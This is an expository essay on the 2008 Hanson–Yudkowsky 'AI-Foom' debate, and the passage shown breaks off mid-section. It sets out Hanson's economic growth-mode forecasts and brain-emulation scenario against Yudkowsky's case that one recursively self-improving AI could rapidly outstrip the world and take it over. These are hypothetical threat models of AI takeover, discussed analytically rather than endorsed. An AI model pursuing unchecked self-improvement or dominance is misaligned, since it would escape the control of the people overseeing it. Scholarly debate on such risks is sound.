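# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate: An Economic and an Agentic Account of the Arrival of Machine Intelligence

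## What was debated, by whom and in what order

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, debated how machine intelligence will arrive, mostly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they wrote together. Yudkowsky held that a single AI might improve itself, within weeks or even hours, from something nobody had noticed into something more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He too expected machine intelligence to speed everything up enormously, but he expected many firms, teams and machines to share in the speed-up. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected the posts as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Writers on the subject still cite it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026),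 for example, cites the book for its direct treatment of the limits to self-improvement.

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher, but he wrote that he relied most on the ideas of people who study economic growth. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, which in 2008 was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He worked mainly on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose final values and behaviour are good for people. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the debate as a book, and the front matter describes him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". The chapters end with comments by the people who wrote the posts, and the book links to the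 original blog for the full discussion, including readers' comments.

Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller also wrote guest posts. Shulman argued that even in Hanson's preferred scenario, where human brains are copied into software, one project could outpace the others because its copied engineers could work on making the copies cheaper. Miller sketched a version of this scenario in which the first such copy runs on hardware worth billions of dollars.

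### The order of events

The argument began before November. In June 2008 Hanson posted a forecast that treated machine intelligence as the next in a short series of jumps in the rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with an essay on "optimization", his word for the ability of evolution and human designers to reliably find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. He presented the essay as a first step toward explaining his views. Hanson replied the same day. They also talked at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested using production functions, the equations economists use to relate inputs to output. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to yield numbers.

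Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November by describing UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. From 18 November, posts were frequent for about three weeks. On 7 December Hanson began to wind up, saying that the discussion had taken more time than he had planned or could spare. The main exchange ended on 15 December.

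| Date | Post or event | Chapter in the e-book |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2008 | Yudkowsky, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion"; Hanson, "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" | 11, 12 |
| 12 November 2008 | Hanson, "Fund UberTool?" | 1 |
| 18 November 2008 | Yudkowsky, "The Weak Inside View"; Hanson, "Setting the Stage" | 5, 6 |
| 18 November 2008 or later | Hanson, "AI Go Foom" | 10 |
| 22 November 2008 | Hanson, "Emulations Go Foom"; guest posts by Shulman and Miller | 15, 16, 17 |
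| 1–2 December 2008 | Yudkowsky, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff" | 33, 35 |
| 7 December 2008 | Hanson, "Wrapping Up" | 46 |
| 10–11 December 2008 | Hanson, "What Core Argument?"; Yudkowsky, "What I Think, If Not Why" | 53, 54 |
| 15 December 2008 | Yudkowsky, "Not Taking Over the World" | 55 |
| 29 June 2011 | Debate in person at Jane Street Capital | 58 |

The e-book departs from chronological order in a few places, as the right-hand column shows. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, a review of the book, the statistician Haggstrom (2013) notes that this is for the sake of logical flow. The clearest case is the two June posts, which come directly after "AI Go Foom", Hanson's attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's argument. A reader going straight through will therefore take Yudkowsky's essay for a reply to a post that Hanson had not yet written. A February 2010 post by Hanson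 also appears among those from December 2008.

The book misdates "AI Go Foom" to 10 November. The post opens by quoting "Setting the Stage", which Hanson posted on 18 November, and complains that the earlier post had not drawn a response. The 10 may be a misprint for 19. In the correct order, the posts show Hanson spending the second half of November asking Yudkowsky to make his central argument. Yudkowsky preferred to settle the premises one at a time and did not set out the argument at length until 1 December.

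Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. (LessWrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky had moved his writing, gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that Wednesday was the 29th.) The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon "dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against, and the audience voted before and after. The e-book adds a transcript of the debate, two later posts by Hanson, a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky from 2013.

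Many of the posts are more about the disagreement itself than about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who each know the other's estimate of a probability, cannot keep disagreeing about it. Haggstrom observes that they took their continuing disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was reasoning badly, so they kept looking for its source. Haggstrom doubts this inference because nobody has shown which starting assumptions are right.

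### The terms

The idea at the centre of the debate dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, once Alan Turing's research assistant, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) quotes the passage and credits Yudkowsky with coining the notion of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt explosion of this kind. But when Hanson seemed to treat the idea as Yudkowsky's in 2008, Yudkowsky named Good as its source and said that numerous other AI researchers believed something similar.

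In his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky defined "foom" as a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. Ten days later he relaxed the time limit, saying that a foom lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years, and he saw no reason why the human sense of a short time should mark an important boundary on that scale. Anyone testing the prediction has to say which of the two time limits applies.

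The cause of a foom would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Yudkowsky explained it by contrasting two tasks. A capable AI that is asked to write a chess program remains the same AI after writing it. If it is instead asked to find a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can write the new one into its own code and start the next task as a slightly better thinker. He did not count humanity's invention of farming or science as recursive self-improvement, because those inventions did not change the brain's circuitry. Hanson granted that recursive self-improvement differs from such inventions, as any new thing differs from old ones, and asked how much the difference would matter to growth.

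An emulation is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Hanson first called such copies "bots" and then, when readers objected, "ems". They would talk, work and hold opinions as the original person did, but their owners could run them faster and duplicate them. Yudkowsky considered them modified humans, with the usual human virtues and resentments, rather than AI.

A takeoff is local if one project grows rapidly and leaves everyone else behind, and global if the growth runs through the whole world economy. Yudkowsky noted that most people who rejected foom doubted it would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted it would be local. Hanson was willing to believe that an economy of emulations would double every week to month, and in December he allowed that a whole industry of AI developers might also grow very quickly. But he could not see how one developer would get far ahead of the others.

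### Two candidates for machine intelligence

The state of AI in 2008 helps explain why the debaters took copied brains so seriously. Programs played excellent chess, but none could learn and reason across subjects as a person does. One long tradition had tried to write knowledge down in logical form. Its largest project was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been filling for more than two decades. Hanson admired it, but Yudkowsky thought it only recorded human sentences without understanding them. An earlier program of Lenat's, EURISKO, had revised some of its own rules for finding rules, and improved for a while before its progress stalled.

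Hardware was no longer the obvious obstacle. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be, and Yudkowsky judged that he had more or less got it right. Moravec had also calculated that machines of that power would equal a human brain. Yudkowsky attributed the continued absence of human-level AI to the poor state of theory, and wrote that when researchers worked on designs for a general AI, what happened was "mainly nothing". Hanson's impression of the field was no better. He saw endless variations on a few old designs, in systems that had far too little knowledge.

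That left two routes. One, which both men called hand-coding, was to understand thinking well enough to write a program that does it. The other, emulation, was to scan a brain in fine detail, model how each kind of part behaves, and run the whole model on a fast enough computer, without needing to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first. Veteran AI researchers mostly told him that hand-coding was many decades from success, while trends in the technologies needed for emulation suggested something like two to six decades. Yudkowsky agreed that emulation would work eventually, but expected researchers to succeed through insight first. Both men knew about neural networks, from which the leading AI systems of 2026 descend. Yudkowsky included them in a list of five proposals that let people believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works,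 though he added that this belief was not necessarily false.

### What they agreed on, and the one per cent

In "Setting the Stage" Hanson listed seven points on which he thought the two of them were at one:

- Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved thought already.
- Hand-coding and brain emulation were both feasible.
- Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
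- Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
- Mathematics and deep insights, especially from probability theory, can beat trend-fitting and crude analogy.
- Long historical trends hint at the future, but not strongly.
- Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Hanson wrote the list, but Yudkowsky disputes none of it in the reply printed in the book. This was a lot of agreement for 2008, when few academics discussed such things, and it means the debate was not between a believer in powerful AI and a sceptic.

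By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky differed only modestly on which route would succeed first, but greatly on the chance that "a single hand-coded version" would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

The second number is thus Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view, and it is probably low. Two weeks later Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local increase was "likely" at some point in the development of AI, and few people would use that word for a 10% chance. Hanson's own figure, below 1%, covers only the case in which a single hand-coded AI rises suddenly and without warning from almost nothing. It would not have been contradicted if emulations had transformed the economy within a year, or if a dozen rival AIs had together outgrown humanity. At Jane Street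 he said that somebody should still be working on the possibility, that Yudkowsky seemed a good candidate for the job, and that he disputed only the probability.

The two estimates rested on different ways of describing the future. Hanson used an economic framing. He looked at total output, growth rates, trade and the spread of innovations among many parties, and thought it mattered little what went on inside any one of them. Yudkowsky used an agentic framing. He looked at what a single goal-directed mind can do, how it is built, and how its abilities grow when it changes its own design. He complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less, and admitted that he seldom thought about more than one box at a time. These framings also affected what each man noticed about the past. Hanson counted farming among the few events that had ever transformed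 the growth of human capacities. When he raised it in June, Yudkowsky replied that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations.

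## Hanson's case: the next speed-up in a growing economy

Hanson listed farming because it shows up in estimates of how much humanity has produced. Hunters and gatherers took about 250,000 years to double their numbers. Farmers took about 900 years, and the industrial economy takes about 15 years to double its output. Hanson argued that another speed-up of this size is likely, that machine intelligence is the best candidate for its cause, and that much of the world would share in it.

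### Two million years of growth

The figures come from work he had begun a decade earlier. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to two million years of world product, the value of all goods and services. Nobody recorded world product before modern times, but economists can estimate it from population because, through most of history, people who produced more raised more children and stayed about as poor as before. The economic historian Brad DeLong had done this as far back as one million BC. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer ones from genetic research: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The data for the long hunting era therefore consist of these two estimates and a population figure for its end. Nearly all of the 54 data points come from the farming and industrial eras.

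A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at fixed intervals. No single exponential fits the series, because growth has sped up so much. A curve that accelerates continuously also fits poorly. Hanson's best one was off by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. Adding four exponentials brought the average error down to 1.8%. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

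He therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which allows a transition to be sudden or gradual. If x is the contribution of the older economy and y that of the newer one, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a equals 1, the two contributions add. A higher value makes the transition sharper, which suits farmers and hunters competing for the same land. A value near zero makes it slower, which suits industry and farming, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. The best fit needed only three exponentials, with a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry.

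| Growth mode | Largest part of the economy from | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry (CES fit) | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 times |
| Industry (sum of four exponentials) | 1903 | 15 years | about 60 times farming's rate |

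The first row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson included it because no human economy could begin until an animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved. The two rows for industry describe the same period. In the CES fit, the 15-year doubling time of recent decades is a stage in a long transition, and the economy will double every 6.3 years once that transition is complete. *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, presented the argument to general readers with the simpler doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, and speed-ups of about 250 and 60.

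Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start sooner is that a growth mode needs an economy of a certain size or density before it can begin. People could settle as farmers once they knew enough about plants and animals to live off one place. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists who shared technical knowledge, and these needed a large, dense economy to support them. He cited evidence, which he called weak, that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Science may have been the small, fast-growing sector whose growth rate the whole economy later matched.

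### From fifteen years to a few weeks

The forecast comes from one division. Take industry's doubling time and divide it by the factor by which an earlier transition sped up growth.

| Industry's doubling time | Speed-up of 60 | Speed-up of 150 | Speed-up of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 91 days | 37 days | 22 days |
| 6.3 years | 38 days | 15 days | 9 days |

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson starts from a doubling time of 15 years, applies speed-ups of 60 to 250, and concludes that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those inputs actually give three weeks to three months. The bottom row comes much closer to his answer, so he had probably carried over an earlier doubling time of about six years. His 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* had described industry as slowly approaching a six-year doubling time, 150 times faster than farming.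 Hanson's *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) does start from 15 years, and forecasts a doubling time of a few weeks to a few months.

An economy that doubles every 91 days grows 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every 22 days grows about 100,000-fold, and one that doubles every 9 days grows more than a trillion-fold.

The evidence for the six-year figure is thin. With the same number of adjustable parameters, the CES fit has a total squared error only 8.5% smaller than that of the sum of four exponentials. Hanson also tried both methods on data that stopped in 1900 to see how well they would have forecast the next century. World output grew 37-fold, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the CES fit, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, growth between 1950 and 2003 was fairly steady, with little sign of recent acceleration,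 which counts against the idea that the economy is still speeding up towards a doubling every six years.

The sum of exponentials gives much vaguer forecasts. It counts the odd 58-year mode as an era, so the past speed-ups range from about 4-fold to over 250-fold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson announced the first version of the paper in June 1998, in a message headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. The CES fit gave a narrower range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and in the abstract of a later version Hanson wrote that the record "weakly" suggests a doubling time in days. The range narrowed more because of the choice of formula than because of new data about the past. All these forecasts depend on the earlier speed-ups being a good guide to the next one, and Yudkowsky denied that they are.

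Hanson estimated the date by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. Hunting lasted for nine doublings, farming for seven, and industry had reached ten by 2008, so on that comparison the next transition was overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the change would come around 2075. He trusted the dates less than the growth rates because the CES model, when fitted only to data up to 1900, put industry's takeover at 2060 instead of 2020.

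The change would be abrupt by ordinary standards. If it were as gradual, relative to its size, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. It might then grow a million-fold over the next two years. The 1998 paper gives an example in which growth in 2041 is 6% above its previous rate, rising from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. Hanson thought such growth would probably run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

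In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson made the forecast falsifiable by predicting that within a century or so, the world economy would shift, over no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster. One reader complained that a century is a long time to wait for a test. Hanson also looked for a test in the past. If transitions resemble one another, growth should have picked up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He took new finds of very early stone-tipped spears as support for this.

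Hanson was moderately confident in this forecast. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. In the opening of the magazine article, he expects a break more dramatic than farming or industry, but he complained on his blog that his last draft had said only that such a break "may follow".

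Even so, Hanson forecast extremely fast growth. The economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to one month in about five years, which would transform the world before most governments had finished one or two terms. He made the forecast without assuming any particular innovation, though he allowed that the new growth rate might depend on which one came next. He forecast how fast the whole economy would grow but did not specify who would own the growth.

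### Why he expected the gains to spread

Hanson's answer depends on where improvements come from. In a 2006 column for Business Week, he argued that the most important innovations are "the millions of small changes" people constantly make. Large inventions such as the steam engine are rare, and several people tend to invent them independently, so losing any one inventor would matter little.

The IEEE Spectrum article argues that even a spectacular improvement to one of a tractor's thousands of parts usually improves the tractor only slightly, and that repeating the improvement helps less each time. Computing power per dollar doubled every couple of years, but people typing letters hardly noticed. Most of the small gains come from the people who build and use a thing, so it improves faster as more people use it. Larger systems average over more parts, so the world economy, the largest system,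 should improve most smoothly. From 1950 to 2003, no single technology had much visible effect on world output figures.

On this view, a small team working in secret is cut off from most of the people who would improve its work. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if rapid self-improvement by a small group could work anywhere, it should have worked there. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book, Hanson doubts that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because it also needed "thousands of small insights" that only a large community of builders and users could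 supply.

Improvements also pass between competitors. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) argues that the first to adopt a new growth mode have gained a smaller advantage each time, and offers three possible reasons. First, where groups cannot learn from each other, a better method spreads only when those who have it displace those who lack it. Early humans could not teach their methods to other apes, but the neighbours of farmers could copy farming. Second, people who trade with each other depend on each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on everyone else. Third, fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a leader's descendants have less time to crowd out others before rivals catch up. Hanson admitted that this third reason would weaken if generation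 times changed, and machines that copy themselves in an afternoon would shorten them greatly.

Hanson concluded from these trends that the next transition would bring only "a moderate amount of inequality". He meant moderate compared with one AI in a basement taking over the world. By that standard, Western Europe's lead over its colonies would also count as moderate.

Hanson has to explain why growth has jumped at all if progress is so smooth. In his 2022 essay he distinguishes innovation from "meta-innovation", which is improvement in how people try things out and pass on what works. In his view, innovation is smooth, but meta-innovation has come in four enormous lumps (natural selection, culture, farming and industry), each probably set off by one final step. This concedes an important point to Yudkowsky, that a single discovery can change the pace of everything. But Hanson thought all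 four lumps were better ways of spreading innovations. The case is clear for natural selection and fairly clear for culture. For farming he suggests a newly connected network of travel, trade and conquest, and for industry the European networks of experts, but he is much less sure of both. If the pattern holds, the next jump will come from faster sharing, and a project that keeps its improvements to itself will miss most of the benefit.

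### Why machine labour

Hanson chose machine intelligence as the most likely cause of the next jump by comparing how much of the economy different technologies would affect. Nanotechnology that could build almost anything would still mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. Farming, energy and transport are also small shares of the economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Cheap artificial workers would therefore affect nearly every part of the economy at once.

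Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson explained this by comparing the spread of machines to rising water. Tasks that people do better than machines are dry land, and the water rises as machines get cheaper. So far it has covered the land gradually, and the remaining human work has usually become more valuable. Emulations would be about as good as people at most jobs, so those jobs form a wide plateau at nearly the same height. Once an emulation costs slightly less than human wages, a small further drop in cost would flood the whole plateau.

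Growth would then speed up for three reasons. A factory can turn out a computer much faster than a family and a school can turn out an adult, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would fall with it. A richer economy that runs on computers would also spend more on improving them. Hanson's argument requires only that machine workers be cheap and quick to make, not that they be cleverer than people or become cleverer over time.

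Hanson did not show that these causes add up to a doubling time of weeks. Formal models he mentioned in 1998, including one of his own, gave a doubling time of about a year, or possibly much less. In the 2008 article, he took the figure of a week to a month from the historical pattern and used the economics of machine labour to argue that such speeds were believable.

### The emulation scenario, step by step

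On 22 November 2008 Hanson applied this reasoning to brain emulation in a post called "Emulations Go Foom". The title borrows Yudkowsky's word "foom", but the post describes growth that is not local. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the post along with a long argument from its comments.

Hanson's scenario begins with investors deciding whether to fund an emulation. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage, allowing for its speed, has little direct use. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. When an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, it might be worthwhile for society, but nobody will fund it, because investors would keep only a small part of the benefit and could not tell a sound project from the many crazy ones. When the price of the same 1% chance falls below a billion, dozens of groups try.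 This is plausible because, if the prize is worth ten trillion dollars, a 1% chance of it is worth a hundred billion, and a group that expected to keep only a fiftieth of the prize would still profit on average.

In Hanson's scenario, most of the projects fail within a decade because few investors will put up with ten years of losses. The other groups learn what to avoid from each failure, and eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson found it hard to see how this group could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. The rivals might have to start again if there were many very different ways to emulate a brain, but he could not imagine many, and he expected investors to put in enormous sums as soon as the news got out.

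At this stage the emulation is probably far too expensive to sell, so the leader works to make it cheaper. Its engineers leave out details of the simulated brain and check that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. A few important insights would help, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements, which rivals would be finding too.

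Someone starts selling emulations when their cost falls well below the wages of a profession whose members are willing to be scanned. Selling them risks giving away secrets, but the revenue is too large to refuse. It may then take months or years to win over regulators, work out how to market emulations, and reorganise workplaces around them. Different groups may be the first to emulate a brain, to sell emulations, and to make them really cheap. Success also depends on suppliers, distributors and thousands of production details.

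Hanson thought the winner might earn many trillions of dollars, far more than Bill Gates's fortune, and that the country where this happened might even dominate the world as Britain once did. He saw no way for it to go further without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. But the year's lead matters more than he allowed, because an economy that doubles every month, rather than every 15 years, doubles twelve times in a year and grows by a factor of about 4,000. His conclusion holds only if the leader uses up most of its advantage while emulations are still expensive and the economy is still growing slowly.

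After that, owners put their fastest emulations to work improving emulations and computer chips. Some groups try larger changes to the copied minds, and others build infrastructure so that fast minds can work together in firms and cities. Emulations and their owners come to dominate the economy, which settles into a new, faster and roughly steady rate of growth. Growth stays steady because researchers find the easy improvements first, as in earlier eras, while a richer society can put more effort into finding the hard ones. Within a few years there might be another jump, or growth might reach its limits.

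### Motives, property and law

The scenario leaves out other kinds of machine intelligence, as Hanson pointed out when readers objected to it. It also assumes that most projects want profit, so they would choose whom to scan by sanity and earning power, with little concern for loyalty, and the copies would be no more united than people are. "Ever watch twins fight," he asked, or ideologues split into factions? The copies sound more alike in his IEEE Spectrum article, which ends with the possibility that investors would choose the most docile workers and fill the world with trillions of copies of a few such minds.

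Hanson left the legal position of emulations open. They might be slaves, free workers who rent their bodies and face eviction if they cannot pay, debtors, or illegal residents. In each case, competition would push wages down to roughly what an emulation needs to keep running, far below what a human can live on. Hanson preferred free emulations and saw nothing obviously wrong in experimenting on willing ones. A ban on emulations would need harsh worldwide enforcement, because the profits would otherwise create a huge black market.

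Most people would then have to live on what they owned. Hanson expected land and businesses to gain value about as fast as the economy grew, so even a small holding would support a person comfortably. People who owned nothing would need others to share this wealth with them. Owners would keep their property only if the emulations, who would be far more numerous and faster, respected it. Hanson thought they would, because people who trade and live together seldom go to war, and tall people do not fear that short people will murder them in their sleep. He expected the rich and powerful to refrain from "capricious devastation" out of self-interest, as they always had. Shulman did not believe that property rights or self-interest would survive such a change.

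### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the scenario into a book on how emulations would work, marry, vote and fight. The book assumes that emulations are cheap, and usually that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard findings from physics, economics and other fields. Once investors have scanned about a thousand people who compete for the same jobs, and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, nearly all wages fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Human beings live comfortably at the edges of this society. It lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but far longer for minds that run a thousand times faster than ours.

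The book also assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI are halfway to human ability, but AI has since reversed that order. It bases its forecast of a doubling every few weeks on both the historical trend and the time that factories of the day needed to make their own mass in goods. If factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, the whole economy can double at about that pace. Such growth comes mostly from adding workers and equipment, and innovation contributes less than it does today. In 2022 Hanson still found the scenario plausible, but its reliance on added workers and equipment had become his main doubt. He now thought the earlier jumps had come from better ways of spreading innovations, which a large supply of cheap workers does not provide.

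## Yudkowsky's case: a mind that improves its own design

In November 2008 Hanson grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky's central argument and wrote it out himself in *AI Go Foom* (Hanson 2008). As Hanson reconstructed it, the argument is that a machine can rewrite all of its own code, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A machine that works on improving itself will grow slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts. If the advantage is large enough, one computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

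In a comment he apologised for rushing, Yudkowsky replied that his argument had a different form. He looked at how fast evolution had improved brains and how fast brains had improved technology, then asked what would happen if an AI used many of its ideas to improve its own ability to have ideas. The resulting curve, he wrote, would be flat below a certain threshold and foom above it. He compared this to a wheelbarrow, whose position over time is a straight line on a graph if a labourer pushes it at constant speed, but an exponential curve if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered.

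The two versions differ mainly in the threshold. In Hanson's version, any machine that can edit itself will eventually improve at a runaway pace, while in Yudkowsky's, most such machines make little progress, which fits the record of self-modifying programs up to 2008. Hanson noticed that the argument now depended on which improvements count as improving the improver, and said he would watch closely how Yudkowsky made that distinction.

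### Small targets in a large space

In his June essay, Yudkowsky measured the power of a mind by its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If the parts of a car were put together at random, the result would almost certainly not roll, let alone carry passengers as well as the original did. Working cars are extremely rare among the possible arrangements of those parts, yet engineers produce them reliably. Yudkowsky called anything that reliably hits such targets an optimisation process. Natural selection is one, even though it has no foresight or goals, because it reliably produces organisms that a random string of DNA would almost never produce.

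This measure gives a different history from Hanson's. Farming multiplied the human population about a hundredfold, but Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as many good ideas per year before writing existed. He was interested instead in how settled farmers traded repeatedly and kept records of debts, which led to writing. Their surpluses also allowed a few people to spend their lives on one subject, and he thought one such specialist was worth more than a hundred farmers who occasionally wondered about it.

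### The part that stayed fixed

Cats, beaver dams and bridges belong to the object level, which consists of the things that some process improves. The process itself belongs to the meta level. In biology the meta level is much simpler. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it. Genes hardly ever improve natural selection itself. The exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, were so important that biologists use them to divide the history of life, though Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with ideas of that sort in ten minutes.

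Human brains let people design almost anything and pass their designs on. A beaver cannot work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. People today have the same brain regions as the first farmers. Science and writing teach people to think better, but Yudkowsky considered their effect shallow beside that of the brain itself, arguing that chimpanzees could not use the advice to test their ideas by experiment.

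In late November he split the two levels into five, and on 1 December he described how each had changed.

| Level | Example in human history | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive: the mind's basic algorithms | Brain circuitry | Developed over hundreds of millions of years, then nearly fixed for the last ten thousand |
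| Metaknowledge: how to make discoveries | Science, professional specialisation | Occasional large advances, which feed on one another |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Roughly exponential, though he doubted the word soon after using it |
| Object level | Building a bridge | Exponential or somewhat faster |

If an AI's task is to redesign its own algorithms, the bottom row of this table becomes the top row. The laws of physics and, at first, the processor's machine code would still be fixed, but they do none of the optimising. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can forecast such a machine by extending a graph of output over time, because the graph covers a period in which the improving process stayed almost the same. He thought Hanson's forecast of a monthly doubling was an example of this mistake. He guessed that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the economy's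 doubling time to about seven years, while a self-improving AI might shorten it to far less than a month, so a single forecast could not suit both.

Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, since many past innovations had widened what people could deliberately change, and each had made it easier to improve everything else. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the claim that people's ability to think comes mostly from the brain's algorithms, which they overlook because they cannot observe them. If that ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge instead, then humanity has been improving its main source for a long time.

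### Cascades, insights, cycles and recursion

A steady process can produce sudden progress, and in late November Yudkowsky described several ways this happens. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to writing. He guessed that among our ancestors, modelling other individuals similarly led to modelling oneself, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded cleverness still more. In his phrase, evolution "fell up the stairs" while working at a constant pace.

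An insight is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then separately to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive. A person who understands addition can handle every case. Calculus similarly gave physicists a general method for many problems. Hanson accepted this but thought insights vary greatly in scope, with many small ones and very few large ones.

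A cycle is a process whose output becomes its next input, as when a business reinvests its profits. Newton's discovery of calculus was not a cycle, because nobody could repeat his steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

The fourth item, recursion, occurs when an AI works on the design of its own mind. Lenat's EURISKO came closest to this. It turned its rule "investigate extreme cases" into one about cases close to the extremes, and it became champion of a space-battle game without having played a human before. It stalled even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because it had recursion without insight, so it searched almost blindly. He added a fifth item, "magic", to cover methods that a mind smarter than ours would find and we would not. It is a reason to be very uncertain about the speed of a foom, but not an independent reason to expect one.

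### The chain reaction

The most influential of these comparisons is with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in a squash court in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1.

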